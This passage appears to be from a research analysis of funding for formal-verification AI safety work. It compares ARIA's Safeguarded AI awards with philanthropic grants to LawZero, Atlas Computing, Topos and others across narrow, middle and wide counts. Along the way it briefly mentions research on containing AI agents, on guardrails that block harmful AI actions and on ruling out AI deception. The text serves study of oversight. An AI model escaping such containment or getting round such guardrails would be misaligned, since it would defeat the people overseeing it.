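The table leaves out the £20 million cybersecurity call because ARIA had signed nothing under it by the end of June. By October 2026, Ammann's programme page listed eight cybersecurity projects as funded, without team names or amounts, although ARIA was still promising on its separate funding page to announce the winners. The call was for three to six Blue Teams and one Red Team, or at most seven projects. Eight Blue Teams at the lowest advertised price would use the whole £20 million, so ARIA has either made smaller awards than it planned or committed most of the money. An estimate of £9.5 million, the cost of three Blue Teams at the lowest price and one Red Team, now looks too low.

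These teams use AI to write proofs, but most of the proofs will be about ordinary software. Dalrymple argued in the 2025 interview that protecting the public from AI includes hardening critical systems. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires but now send commands over the internet, and AI lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks. Ammann's call for proposals cites evidence including 22 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found in Firefox in two weeks.

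Finding bugs with AI and fixing them also helps defenders, but Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) explains why it may not be enough. An attacker can use a newly found bug at once, while a defender has to write a fix and install it on old systems that cannot easily stop running. Each fix removes only one bug, whereas a proof can rule out a whole class of them before anyone attacks. On this view, verified software limits the damage from AI even if nobody learns to guarantee how the AI itself behaves.

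The main argument against counting verified software as AI safety is that its proofs would be worth having even without AI. HACMS ran from 2012 to 2017, when the attackers were human. ARIA values a robust defence at a trillion pounds a year or more, based on a 2020 estimate of the cost of cybercrime and before allowing for more capable attackers, so most of that benefit is ordinary security. ARIA also deliberately left verified software out of its 2024 applications call, so counting it now makes the programme's AI safety spending look steadier than it was.

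Proofs about code also do not prevent every attack. The call excludes phishing, badly configured systems and tampering with suppliers, and ARIA estimates that only 30–40% of cyberattack costs do not depend on these methods.

This work belongs in the middle count. It fails the narrow test because the proofs do not limit what an AI system does, but it passes the middle test because ARIA gives AI-enabled attacks as its main reason for funding the work. A reader who considers it security research can use the narrow count, which excludes it. At least one of the eight projects may be an exception, since ARIA mentions "containing AI agents". A proof that an agent cannot escape its container is a guarantee about an AI system, so that project could move to the narrow count once ARIA publishes the project's funding amount.

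### LawZero

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the 2024 definition of guaranteed safe AI, launched LawZero in June 2025. It began with nearly $30 million from donors including Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, according to Waters's *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). In August, LawZero (2025) announced a Gates Foundation grant, without giving its size, and a new total of over $35 million. The two totals suggest that the Gates Foundation and any other new donors gave about $5 million.

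Tallinn gave about three-quarters of the $6.5 million found so far. His share could be much higher or lower if the total included LawZero, because there is no public breakdown of LawZero's funding by donor.

LawZero has since obtained far more public money. Riehl (2026) reported in September, in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, that LawZero had secured C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments. LawZero (2026) describes the sum as "up to" C$300 million, so it is a maximum, like ARIA's awards. At 1.40 Canadian dollars to the US dollar and $1.30 to the pound, it is about £165 million, almost three times the announced budget of Safeguarded AI. The money is neither philanthropy nor ARIA funding, so it belongs on neither side of the comparison, though it could easily be mistaken for donations because LawZero is a non-profit.

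LawZero's main project is Scientist AI, a system meant to make honest predictions without pursuing goals of its own. One use would be to predict whether another AI's next action will cause harm and, if so, block it. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* shows the link to quantitative guarantees most clearly. Bengio objects that ordinary safety tests are spot checks, and proposes calculating, while the AI is running, an upper limit on the probability that a particular action will break a safety specification.

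Estimating risk is difficult because several theories may fit the same data. Suppose an AI wants to run the tank's pump for an extra minute. Under one theory of how the pump works, which has a 90% chance of being right, the risk of an overflow is 1 in 1,000. Under another, which has a 10% chance, the risk is 1 in 5. The average risk is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 2%. A guardrail that blocks actions with a risk above 5% would allow this one if it used the average. A more cautious guardrail would use the highest risk under any theory that is still plausible, which is 20%, and block the action.

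This is close to the kind of specification Ammann wants, which is an upper limit on the probability of harm. A grant for this research alone would pass the narrow test. Shallow Review, an outside survey of AI safety research, also puts LawZero in the same agenda as ARIA and Atlas Computing on its page *Guaranteed-Safe AI*. In a published formal safety case, LawZero argues that the system's accuracy makes deception extremely unlikely.

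The main objection is that the limit depends on the probability given to each theory, which a neural network would have to estimate. If the network gave the second theory almost no probability, the guardrail might ignore that theory and allow the action. Unlike ARIA's design, the guardrail has no certificate that a small trusted program could check. LawZero's money also pays for other things. LawZero expects Scientist AI to generate hypotheses for researchers, and it described the Gates grant as support for safety benchmarks and algorithms that could also help with drug discovery.

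Under the rule for mixed grants, the $35 million goes in the wide count. This is the least comfortable decision in the comparison, because the research on probability limits fits the narrow count better than some of ARIA's theory awards do.

### Mathematics, verified software and alignment theory

XTX Markets, a trading firm, and the non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy launched the AI for Math Fund in December 2024 with $9.2 million. In September 2025 they announced $18 million in grants to 29 projects. The fund supports datasets, software and research that help mathematicians use AI, including work on proof assistants such as Lean, programs that check proofs as people write them.

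Ammann's letter on the cybersecurity call shows why this could help AI safety. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in the proof assistant Lean. In 2026, the organisation that develops Lean used general-purpose AI to translate the widely used compression library zlib into Lean, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. A better proof assistant makes both kinds of work easier.

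But the fund's purpose is mathematics, and a theorem about prime numbers doesn't show how an AI will behave. Dalrymple's reason for cancelling the £18 million machine-learning award also applies here, since AI companies may develop the same abilities without donors' help. The fund belongs in the wide count. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson gave Carnegie Mellon University $20 million for a centre for formal mathematics. That gift would also belong in the wide count, but it dates from 2021 and the philanthropic totals start in 2022. Starting a year earlier would raise the wide total by about a third.

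Renaissance Philanthropy also receives public money. ARIA's list of payments for January to March 2026 includes £1.54 million to Renaissance's British company for research. Nothing in the list connects those payments to mathematics or AI safety, so they should not count on either side of the comparison.

The Beneficial AI Foundation, led by Max Tegmark, works on verified software for AI safety reasons. The same arguments apply to its work as to ARIA's cybersecurity projects, so it belongs in the middle count. Counting ARIA's £20 million but excluding the foundation's work as ordinary security would be unfair to donors. SFF's list contains no grant to the foundation, so the foundation adds nothing to the total for now.

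Donors also fund alignment theory. SFF's $170,000 grant for Technical Alignment Impossibility Proofs goes only in the wide count, because a proof of impossibility would not guarantee anything about how a particular system behaves. Tallinn's $799,900 to ALTER also goes only in the wide count because it is general support, although some of it may have paid for the kind of theory that goes in the narrow count when ARIA funds it.

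University research on verifying neural networks passes the narrow test most directly. Researchers might prove, for example, that a network gives the same answer for every image within a small distance of a given one. A simple method is to track the range of possible values through the network. If an input x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and a unit computes the larger of 0 and 2x − 1, its output must lie between 0 and 0.2. The researchers pass that range to the next layer and repeat until they reach the final answer. This work counts even though many of the researchers are interested in reliability for its own sake, because the narrow test does not depend on motive. Another objection to counting it is that resistance to small changes in an image is a long way from safety in the real world.

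Governments probably pay for most formal-methods AI safety research, but Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were partners in the US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, which offered $20 million in 2023. Only the donors' share of funding for projects that use proofs should count as philanthropic spending. If donors had paid half of the $20 million and a quarter of their money had gone to such projects, the programme would add $2.5 million. These fractions are hypothetical, so the table leaves the programme out.

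| Philanthropic funding since 2022 | Published amount | Enters at |
|---|---|---|
| Four grants for specific projects | $0.37m | Narrow |
| CatColab, modelling software at Topos | $0.30m | Middle |
| Atlas Computing, general support | $3.08m | Middle |
| Topos Institute, general support | $1.93m | Wide |
| ALTER, general support | $0.80m | Wide |
| Technical Alignment Impossibility Proofs | $0.17m | Wide |
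| AI for Math Fund | $18m | Wide |
| LawZero | $35m | Wide |

The philanthropic total is $0.37 million on the narrow count, $3.7 million on the middle count and $59.6 million on the wide count. How LawZero is classified affects these totals far more than any other case. Excluding it would reduce the wide total to $24.6 million, and including it in the narrow count would make that count about 95 times as large. For ARIA, the biggest single decision is whether to include the cybersecurity funding call. Adding all £20 million of it would raise ARIA's middle total by 57%.

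### General support

Most of the donors' money in the middle count is general support for Atlas Computing. Leaving out all general support would cut the middle total from $3.7 million to $0.67 million. Counting all of it assumes that every dollar paid for verification or related tools. That is reasonable for Atlas, whose work is mainly on formal specifications, but not for an organisation with one small verification project. Counting none of it leaves out money that certainly helped pay some of the researchers.

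A share is usually more accurate than either:

counted amount = general support × share of the organisation's work that is on verification

The share could be calculated from the number of staff or the number of projects. Counting projects is easier because organisations often list them, but it gives a project with one part-time researcher the same weight as one with ten people. Staff numbers are better where a team's pages describe what each person does.

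LawZero, which had 15 researchers when it launched, shows how rough the result can be. *Jean-Pierre Falet*, a profile from the research training programme MATS, describes Falet, a LawZero scientist, as focused on AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Counting one researcher in 15 would add $2.3 million of the $35 million to the narrow count, six times its current total. Counting five would add $11.7 million. The profile also lists monitoring and red-teaming among Falet's interests, so even one person's time may need to be divided between categories. Staff shares also leave out computing costs, which can be very large for an organisation that trains AI models.

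Earmarked grants cause a less obvious error, which is to count too much general support. Suppose an organisation has ten researchers who each cost $100,000 a year, and four of them work on verification. An ARIA grant pays for three of those four, and donors cover the other seven researchers with $700,000 of general support. Only one of those seven works on verification, so one-seventh of the donors' money, or $100,000, should count. Adding ARIA's $300,000 gives $400,000, which is what the four researchers cost. Counting 40% of the donors' money, because 40% of the staff work on verification, would give $280,000 from donors and a total of $580,000.

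This matters for Topos, which had signed about £4.4 million of agreements with ARIA by June 2026. If those agreements pay for everyone at Topos who works on verification, none of donors' recent general support should count. But about $1.2 million of the $1.9 million in general support dates from 2022 and 2023, before ARIA had made any awards, and donors may have been paying for much of the verification work then.

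## Published attempts to count government and philanthropic money

Several people have added up funding for AI safety as a whole, but nobody appears to have published a separate total for formal methods. The most detailed recent count puts ARIA at $74 million, the whole £59 million budget converted into dollars. Its author also concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. Government money still overtakes philanthropy with a smaller figure for ARIA, but this probably happened later than 2023.

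### A history that puts ARIA at $74 million

In 2026, a contributor to LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers, published a history of the field based on a table of 323 events between 2005 and June 2026. The author separates four kinds of money: itemised grants, the annual totals that large donors publish, venture capital, and a mixture of pledges, budgets and estimates. The itemised grants total $763.6 million.

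| Type of funder | Itemised grants | Largest sources |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | $415.4m | Open Philanthropy ($176.8m), Survival and Flourishing Fund ($144.0m) |
| Government | $339.0m | UK AI Security Institute ($159.0m), ARIA ($74.0m) |
| AI companies' joint fund | $9.2m | AI Safety Fund |
| Total | $763.6m | |

Philanthropy is still ahead over the whole period, so the claim about 2023 can be true only of new money.

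ARIA's £59 million is $73.75 million at the author's exchange rate of $1.25 to the pound. The notes on method list it among "stated program budgets", next to £100 million for the UK's AI safety taskforce, C$50 million for Canada's safety institute and A$29.9 million for Australia's. But the caption to the main funding chart describes the same sums as itemised grants, with pledges excluded, so anyone who looked only at the chart would think ARIA had already granted $74 million.

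The author treated FTX's Future Fund more strictly. The fund pledged about $160 million at its launch and paid out $18.7 million to named AI safety recipients before it collapsed. The author counts only the $18.7 million as grants and calls the gap the clearest warning of the era. Under the same rule, ARIA's £59 million would count as a pledge, and only its signed awards would count as grants. The two gaps have different causes, since FTX went bankrupt and ARIA's programme still has a year to run.

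"Itemised" also describes the other entries only loosely. The $763.6 million covers just 79 grants, averaging $9.7 million each, whereas the Long-Term Future Fund alone paid 327 grants in 16 months. The SFF figure is the sum of six annual totals. A table like this would not show a $35,000 grant for a proof project at Stanford.

### Does the conclusion survive?

ARIA's figure is not relevant to 2023, because ARIA signed its first Safeguarded AI awards in July 2024. The author counts $242 million for 2022 and 2023 together. The £100 million taskforce and the US National Science Foundation's $20 million Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme probably account for $145 million of that, which leaves about $97 million from donors. Without the taskforce, donors would be far ahead, so the 2023 date depends on one announced budget.

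The taskforce could not have spent £100 million in its first year. It became the AI Security Institute, whose annual budget the author puts at about £50 million ($62.5 million). Adding the science foundation's $20 million gives about $83 million of government money for 2023, though $5 million of that seems to have come from Open Philanthropy. In the same year, SFF distributed $42.3 million and Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million to AI safety. That totals $88 million, so donors probably still gave slightly more than governments.

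ARIA matters more in the next period, from 2024 to June 2026, for which the author counts about $335 million. If all the remaining government money falls in those years, it makes up $194 million of that total. Subtracting this and the AI Safety Fund's $9 million leaves $132 million from donors.

| How ARIA is counted | ARIA | All governments | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced budget | $74m | $194m | $132m |
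| Awards signed by June 2026 | $54m | $174m | $132m |
| Audited spending to March 2026 | $21m | $141m | $132m |

Governments lead in every row, but their $9 million lead in the last row is too small to rely on. That row counts only what ARIA has spent, but it counts the full multi-year budgets of the Canadian and Australian institutes. If those institutes had spent 29% of their budgets, as ARIA has, the government total would fall to about $101 million and donors would lead with $132 million. However, the donor total consists of grants that recipients may not have spent, so comparing awards is fairer. If the Canadian and Australian institutes had awarded 73% of their budgets, as ARIA has, governments would lead by $159 million to $132 million.

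On both the philanthropic and government sides, the comparison omits more money than is in dispute at ARIA. Open Philanthropy's itemised grants come to $176.8 million, but its annual totals add up to about $304.5 million, $128 million more. Much of that difference probably predates 2022, since the highest annual total was for 2021. The count also has no grants for 2026, when SFF expected to distribute $20–40 million. The government total excludes the AI Security Institute's annual budget. At £50 million a year, the institute would have spent about $156 million between January 2024 and June 2026, more than all the donors' recorded grants for that period.

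Governments now probably provide more new money for AI safety than donors do, mainly because of the AI Security Institute. Much of the institute's budget pays for its own staff and computing, so universities and charities cannot apply for that money.

None of this gives a ratio for formal methods, because the author doesn't name formal verification as a research direction and the table has no separate column for recipients. SFF's $144 million covers every kind of AI safety work, so comparing it with ARIA's $74 million would overstate philanthropic spending on formal methods. From 2022 to 2025, Topos and ALTER, the two recipients in SFF's records most clearly connected with formal methods, received about $2.8 million, or 2% of what SFF distributed.

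### Counting people instead of money

Counting researchers avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on exchange rates, VAT or invoice dates. It can also include people whose work on proofs never appears in a grant, such as a lecturer on a university salary. It would also show whether ARIA's large software contracts employ many more people than donors' small grants do.

The best-known estimates come from a yearly survey of research agendas. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* aimed to show funders which agendas already had money and how much, but this proved hard to do. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* dropped the attempt: "We don't collate public funding figures."

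For guaranteed safe AI, the 2025 edition lists Manifund, ARIA, Coefficient Giving, SFF and "Mila / CIFAR" (two Canadian research organisations) as funders. The list has no amounts, so Manifund, with one known grant of $30,000 in this field, looks as important as ARIA. Coefficient Giving also paid for the survey.

Arb Research estimates that guaranteed safe AI has the equivalent of 10 to 100 people working full-time. This range is too wide to show what share of the field donations could fund. Published donations in 2025 came to $560,000, or about £430,000 at $1.30 to the pound. If a researcher costs £150,000 a year including overheads, that would pay for about three people, or between 3% and 30% of the field.

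ARIA's accounts can narrow the range a little. The survey covers the year to the end of November 2025, during which ARIA spent about £10.5 million on Mathematics for Safe AI, assuming it spent evenly within each financial year. That would pay for 70 people at £150,000 each. If the field had only ten people, ARIA alone would have spent more than £1 million on each. The true number is therefore probably well above ten, unless the estimate leaves out most of ARIA's teams.

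Shallow Review may well leave out some of ARIA's contractors, because it concentrates on papers and blog posts, while ARIA's largest contracts are with software developers. Its page for the agenda lists authors for four publications, 20 different people in all. Thirteen of them worked on one benchmark for AI-written verified programs. Some of the 20 probably spent only a few weeks on this work, and many of ARIA's contractors would not be among them.

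The survey also excludes automated cybersecurity, so its estimates may never include the teams in ARIA's £20 million cybersecurity call. The next edition could therefore report a stable headcount even if ARIA's spending had increased substantially.

Related work is spread across other entries. The survey gives 5 to 10 people for "asymptotic guarantees", the attempt to prove that a safety method would work given enough data and computing power. The only funder listed in that entry is the AI Security Institute. Vanessa Kosoy's learning theory has its own entry, with three people. Adding the entries could count someone twice, because people can appear under several agendas. David Dalrymple, for example, is listed under both guaranteed safe AI and asymptotic guarantees.

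Bengio's Scientist AI has another entry, with an estimated 1 to 10 people and ARIA among its funders. LawZero, which develops Scientist AI, launched with 15 researchers. The estimate could be right if some of them worked on other things, or if Arb counted them under guaranteed safe AI, where it also lists LawZero. It could also be too low, since Arb spent about two hours on each entry and describes its team as non-specialists in almost all of the subjects.

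Estimates of a project's headcount can be far off. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* estimated that 1 to 10 people worked on the researcher Alex Altair's project, and Altair corrected this in a comment to an average of two. The midpoint of the range, 5.5, is almost three times that number. Nobody seems to have published a similar correction for guaranteed safe AI. ARIA could provide one by asking its teams how many people they employ.

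Another reader found more serious errors in the 2025 edition. The entry for the company AE Studio listed three publications under invented titles, although the links led to real work. It also cited a published criticism of the company's approach that did not seem to exist, with a placeholder for a link. The reader suspected that a language model had written the entry and wondered how many others had the same problem. In reply to a separate question, Arb said that its team had written the whole review and had used language models for specific tasks such as sorting links. The errors are a reason to check an entry before relying on it, though they do not show that the figures for guaranteed safe AI are wrong.

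### Databases and older estimates

Estimates of total spending on AI safety have disagreed for years. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* collects several early ones. The Centre for Effective Altruism put the 2017 total at about $9 million. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated $40 million for 2019, counting only money connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated $10–50 million for 2020.

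The LessWrong history gives a very different figure for 2017, $43.2 million from Open Philanthropy alone. Of that, $30 million was a single grant for general support of OpenAI. Whether to count this grant is the same problem as whether to count general support for Topos, but the sum is much larger. Even without it, Open Philanthropy's remaining $13.2 million is more than the other estimate for the entire field.

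Manifund's Trace is the largest current database. According to *Announcing Trace*, it covers $2.8 billion of AI safety funding since 2003, from more than 700 funders to more than 1,800 recipients. That is 3.7 times the $763.6 million in the LessWrong history. Part of the difference comes from Manifund's guesses, marked as estimates in the database, for funders that do not report their grants.

Trace is the most useful of these sources for finding donations, because readers can search it by recipient. It is much less useful for comparing donors with ARIA, because its list of sources in late August 2026 included the AI Security Institute but not ARIA. Some ARIA money could still enter through recipients' own disclosures, but a government funding total based on Trace would probably miss most of Safeguarded AI's funding.

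Its sources include both SFF's records and Jaan Tallinn's list of his own donations, which overlap, so many of his grants could appear twice unless Manifund removes the duplicates. AI assigned most of the cause-area labels, and Manifund warns that they may be inaccurate. A label would be especially unreliable for an organisation with as many interests as Topos.

Another 2026 overview, *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, is for people looking for grants. It describes what each funder supports and how to apply, but does not group the money by research method. It also reports that the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000, is in a transitional period and may pay late, which matters to independent researchers in this field.

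## The ratio under different assumptions, and the resources it leaves out

On the middle count, the agreements ARIA has signed since January 2024 are worth about 12 times donors' published grants. That count covers proofs about AI systems, as well as verified software and proof tools when they are funded for AI safety reasons. On the narrow count, which requires a guarantee about an AI system, the ratio is 36. On the wide count, which adds AI for mathematics and everything donors gave LawZero, it is 1.1. Whether ARIA's funding far exceeds philanthropy's or roughly equals it therefore depends on which work is counted.

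### Making the two sides comparable

The calculation is a single division:

ratio = ARIA's money ÷ identifiable philanthropic money

A grant is identifiable if a public record lists its donor, recipient, amount and date. The ARIA and philanthropic amounts must be for the same stage and period, in the same currency, and counted by the same rule.

The biggest difficulty in comparing ARIA with foundations is that they count money at different stages. Foundations usually report a multi-year grant in full on its award date, while ARIA's accounts record costs as recipients do the work. If work proceeds at an even rate, only about £1.3 million of the £4.0 million contract that ARIA signed with Obsidian Systems in July 2025 would count as expenditure by the end of March 2026. The ratio should therefore use the amounts awarded by both ARIA and the foundations.

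Comparing expenditure is possible, but someone first has to spread the donors' grants over time:

spending to date = grant × months since it began ÷ length in months

Schmidt Sciences' $300,000 grant to Atlas Computing began in February 2025. If it runs for two years, 14 of the 24 months had passed by the end of March 2026, so $175,000 counts as spent. Donors rarely publish the length of a grant, so the estimates below assume two years for every grant. Where the starting month is unknown, they assume the grant began in the middle of the award period. They count the 2026 grants as unspent in March because the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) did not expect to announce its main recommendations until September.

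ARIA's spending also has to be estimated, because ARIA does not divide the £16.9 million in its accounts by type of work. That total was about 83% of what recipients would have spent at an even rate. Applying the same percentage gives £8.1 million for the narrow count and £11.8 million for the middle one. This assumes that spending on theory grants and software contracts fell equally far behind that rate, which is only a guess.

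The period starts in January 2024, the year ARIA made its first awards in the field. An earlier start would add $2.1 million in donations from 2022 and 2023, all of it in the wide count.

The exchange rate is $1.30 to the pound, a round number between the US tax authority's yearly averages of about $1.28 for 2024 and $1.32 for 2025. Using $1.25 instead would lower every ratio by 4%, which is too little to matter here.

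### The results

The last column is the amount of undisclosed giving that would make the two sides equal.

| Comparison | Count | ARIA | Donors | Ratio | Undisclosed giving needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awards against awards | Narrow | $13.4m | $0.37m | 36 | $13.0m |
| | Middle | $45.5m | $3.7m | 12 | $41.8m |
| | Wide | $62.2m | $57.5m | 1.1 | $4.6m |
| Expenditure against expenditure, to March 2026 | Narrow | $10.6m | $0.09m | 121 | $10.5m |
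| | Middle | $15.3m | $0.5m | 29 | $14.8m |
| | Wide | $21.9m | $20.6m | 1.1 | $1.3m |
| ARIA's budget against donors' awards (a mismatch) | Narrow | $76.7m | $0.37m | 206 | $76.3m |
| | Middle | $76.7m | $3.7m | 20 | $73.0m |
| | Wide | $76.7m | $57.5m | 1.3 | $19.2m |

The awards rows are the best guide. The expenditure ratio of 121 depends on one $100,000 grant from Good Ventures to Atlas, whose exact date is unknown, so it is close to meaningless. The middle expenditure ratio depends on three grants, and it falls from 29 to 22 if donors' grants last one year instead of two. Under the same assumption, the wide ratio falls from 1.1 to about 0.6, because LawZero would have spent its money twice as fast.

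Readers are most likely to see the comparison in the budget rows, because £59 million is the figure that ARIA announced and the easiest to find. Using £59 million instead of the £16.9 million in the accounts multiplies the ratio by about 3.5, whatever donors gave. Donors have published $6.5 million of grants since 2022 for this field and the organisations closest to it. Measured against those grants, the ratio is 3.4 using the accounts and 11.8 using the budget.

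The second of those is almost the same as the middle awards ratio only because two errors roughly cancel, and there is no reason to expect that to happen again next year. The budget is too high for ARIA's side, and the $6.5 million is too high for the donors' side because it includes general support for Topos and ALTER that the middle count leaves out.

### What moves the ratio most

The ratio depends heavily on the end date. ARIA's lists stop in June 2026, and SFF probably announced most of its 2026 grants later. Stopping both sides at the end of June would remove $3.0 million from the donors' middle total and raise the ratio from 12 to 62. Continuing both to December would add ARIA's cybersecurity awards, making the ratio 19 if ARIA has signed the full £20 million. The ratio for the end of 2026 is probably between 12 and 19, and it would be much higher without SFF's $2.8 million grant to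 Atlas.

LawZero has a similar effect on the narrow count. The narrow ratio is 36 if none of LawZero's $35 million is included. It falls to 5 if one-fifteenth is included, as if one of the 15 researchers at LawZero's launch worked on quantitative guarantees, and to 1.1 if five-fifteenths is included. If more than about 37% of the $35 million paid for this work, donors gave more than ARIA on the narrow count, even without any hidden gifts.

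LawZero's funding does not strictly pass the test for an identifiable grant either, since nobody has published how much each donor gave. The wide count includes it because the recipient, the total and the main donors are public. Without LawZero, the wide ratio is 2.8.

Hidden gifts could not plausibly close the $41.8 million gap on the middle count, which is larger than SFF's entire 2025 round across all causes. Topos's accounts allow for at most about $1.4 million of unexplained private income over three years. Closing the gap would take about 30 organisations with that much unexplained income, all of it for verification. Closing the $13.0 million gap on the narrow count would take about nine. On the wide count, one large anonymous gift could put donors ahead, so it would be wrong to say that either side leads.

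Mistakes in counting ARIA's spending can also be large. In March 2026, ARIA awarded £23.1 million to Convergent Research, which also receives the donors' money for Atlas. None of this award belongs in the comparison because, according to ARIA's annual report, Convergent will use it to set up two organisations for brain interfaces and ecosystems. Including it would raise the middle ratio from 12 to 20.

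By contrast, tax makes little difference. If all the contracts in ARIA's lists include VAT at the full rate, removing it would lower ARIA's wide total by about 10%.

### Who started the agenda

Philanthropic funding for the field began before ARIA's, so a ratio of 12 does not mean that ARIA created the field. Tallinn was supporting Topos and ALTER in the first half of 2022, before ARIA legally existed. ARIA recorded no research spending before April 2024, so on the wide count the ratio for 2022 and 2023 is zero.

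But those grants are weak evidence that Tallinn started the agenda, because they were general support and Topos's mathematics has many uses besides AI safety. The ideas also came from several sources. Dalrymple published an outline called the "open agency architecture", with a formal world model and a verification step, in December 2022, a month before ARIA was established. The US military's HACMS programme had tested verified software against attackers in the 2010s.

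ARIA's main contribution seems to have been scale and new people. Donors had been supporting a handful of specialist non-profits. Of the 21 theory grants ARIA signed between July and September 2024, 15 went to universities, including Strathclyde, Kent, Sussex and Pisa, and these made up 70% of the money. Most of the project titles do not mention AI, so many of these teams had probably worked on verification or related mathematics for other reasons. If this reading is right, ARIA was the first to fund this agenda across many ordinary computer science departments, though it did not invent the agenda.

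Anyone writing a history of the field would need to ask the researchers when they began this work and who paid them at the time. Even an exact ratio for 2024 to 2026 would not show this, because the early funding was small.

### Who would pay if ARIA stopped

The ratio covers money already promised. Funding after the programme ends in December 2027 depends on whether other funders want to take over and how quickly they can.

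All the donations in the middle count since January 2024 come to £2.9 million, which would last about ten weeks at the rate recipients spent ARIA's money in 2025–26. Six recipients, including Galois, hold 65% of the money in ARIA's programme agreements, and three software companies (Hash, Ink & Switch and Obsidian Systems) hold 43%. If ARIA gave its 60 days' notice, a software company could move its engineers to other clients, where they would keep their jobs but stop working on proof tools.

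There have been two small tests of private demand. The larger came when ARIA cancelled its £18 million machine-learning award in autumn 2025. Applicants had to show at least £3.6 million in outside commitments, so some donors or investors may have been ready to pay. If any of them had gone on to fund a bidder without ARIA, that would be good evidence of private demand. ARIA's grants for preparing bids probably went to Recursive Safeguarding, a small company, and the Manufacturing Technology Centre, neither of which appears among the philanthropic grants counted here. That is a reason to doubt that donors rescued the project, although commitments conditional on ARIA's award may have lapsed.

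The other test is what happened when the first theory grants ended. Almost all of them lasted 12 months and ran out around September 2025. Among the theory teams, only the two Topos organisations have large increases in ARIA's lists up to June 2026. Other teams could have received increases too small for ARIA to list, or larger ones between October and December 2025, the quarter missing from the lists.

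The Glasgow Lab for AI Verification, a small company with a £334,686 theory grant, may show what happens when a grant ends. ARIA's lists include six payments to it of between £25,000 and £30,000 from November 2024 to August 2025, but none in the first half of 2026. Payments may have continued at slightly below the £25,000 threshold for listing. If they stopped, the lab needed another source of income within months, and the totals above include no published donation to it. Unlike a professor, who still has a salary when a grant ends, a small company may not be able to wait for new funding.

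A new government programme is at least as likely to replace ARIA as donors are. Still, donors could give more than they do now once ARIA stops paying for verification tools, since they have little reason to fund them while it does. Tallinn gave far more than £2.9 million to other causes through SFF in 2025 alone. None of the main donors appears to have said what they would do in 2028, which would be the best evidence.

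### Did ARIA displace donations or attract them?

Economists have found that public money can either discourage or encourage private funding. In a 2011 study of more than 8,000 US charities, James Andreoni and Abigail Payne found that government grants reduced private donations by about 75% of the grant's value, almost entirely because charities cut back on fundraising once they had the grant. By contrast, Sabrina Howell's 2017 study of US Department of Energy research grants to start-ups found that an early grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital.

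This field needs Howell's method. She compared companies that narrowly won a grant with those that narrowly missed one, so the two groups were similar apart from the money. ARIA could run the same comparison on its applicants because it knows who applied and how reviewers rated them. It does not publish the ratings and is exempt from Freedom of Information requests, so outsiders cannot run the comparison themselves.

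What outsiders have is a short series of donations. On the middle count, it gives little support to the idea of displacement:

| Year | Donors' grants, middle count |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $0 |
| 2023 | $0 |
| 2024 | $300,000 |
| 2025 | $300,000 |
| 2026 | $3,048,000 |
| Before November 2025, year uncertain | $100,000 |

Published donations for this work were close to zero before ARIA made its first awards, so ARIA had almost none to displace. Donations then rose, though most of the 2026 figure is again the one grant to Atlas. ARIA may have helped by making the field look more credible, but AI systems were also becoming much better at writing proofs, which would have interested donors anyway.

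ALTER, the Israeli non-profit, is the best candidate for displacement. Tallinn gave it $739,900 in 2022 and 2023. A team there led by Vanessa Kosoy then won one of ARIA's theory awards. Tallinn's published grants to ALTER since the start of 2024 total $60,000, plus a matching pledge of $22,000. ARIA does not list ALTER by name, but the award may be the £345,117 grant to Ashgro, an American charity that receives money for other groups' projects. If so, it would have replaced about 60% of what Tallinn had given.

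The timing and ARIA's rule against second grants for the same activities both fit this explanation, but the fall could equally be due to different evaluators choosing ALTER's grants in 2023 and 2025. Asking ALTER whether it applied for less money after winning ARIA's award would do much to settle the question, and Andreoni and Payne's result is a reason to look at the charity's behaviour first.

Topos is mild evidence against displacement, since its private income rose in the year when ARIA's money first became important.

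A few signs also suggest that ARIA and donors responded to one another. In June 2026, ARIA paid Atlas Computing £60,000 to sponsor an event or workshop, probably before SFF announced its $2.8 million grant to Atlas. It would be a stretch to say that the payment attracted the grant, because Atlas had already raised almost $2.1 million and the sponsorship was worth less than 3% of SFF's grant. But the payment does mean that ARIA was in contact with the organisation that donors now support most heavily.

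ARIA and philanthropic donors also appear to have pursued a shared idea in hardware. In autumn 2024, ARIA planned to spend £85,000 on a report about flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, the AI-chip technology that SFF's $4.1 million round supported that year. In October, ARIA signed an £85,560 contract with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, probably for this report. The donors' round was about 37 times as large as ARIA's contract. Neither amount is included in the middle count.

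ARIA collects some evidence about private money. Its 2025–26 annual report lists £2.4 million in follow-on funding for fellows in a neurotechnology scheme, and more than £7.5 million raised by 26 new companies that one of its partners supported across ARIA's opportunity spaces. It lists no such figure for Mathematics for Safe AI. In spring 2025, ARIA planned to spend about £50,000 on collecting yearly data from the people it funds about the effects of their work. If ARIA published the answers on outside funding for each programme, donors would learn more than they could from any ratio, at little cost to ARIA.

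Large-scale displacement looks unlikely on present evidence, because donors were giving so little beforehand. Displacement at one or two organisations is quite possible. Attraction is plausible, but the case for it rests mostly on timing.

### Money outside both totals

A ratio of 12 means that ARIA accounts for 92% of the combined spending by ARIA and philanthropists. Its share of all funding for the research is smaller, because other governments, investors, companies and universities also pay for some of it, and several of them spend more than ARIA does.

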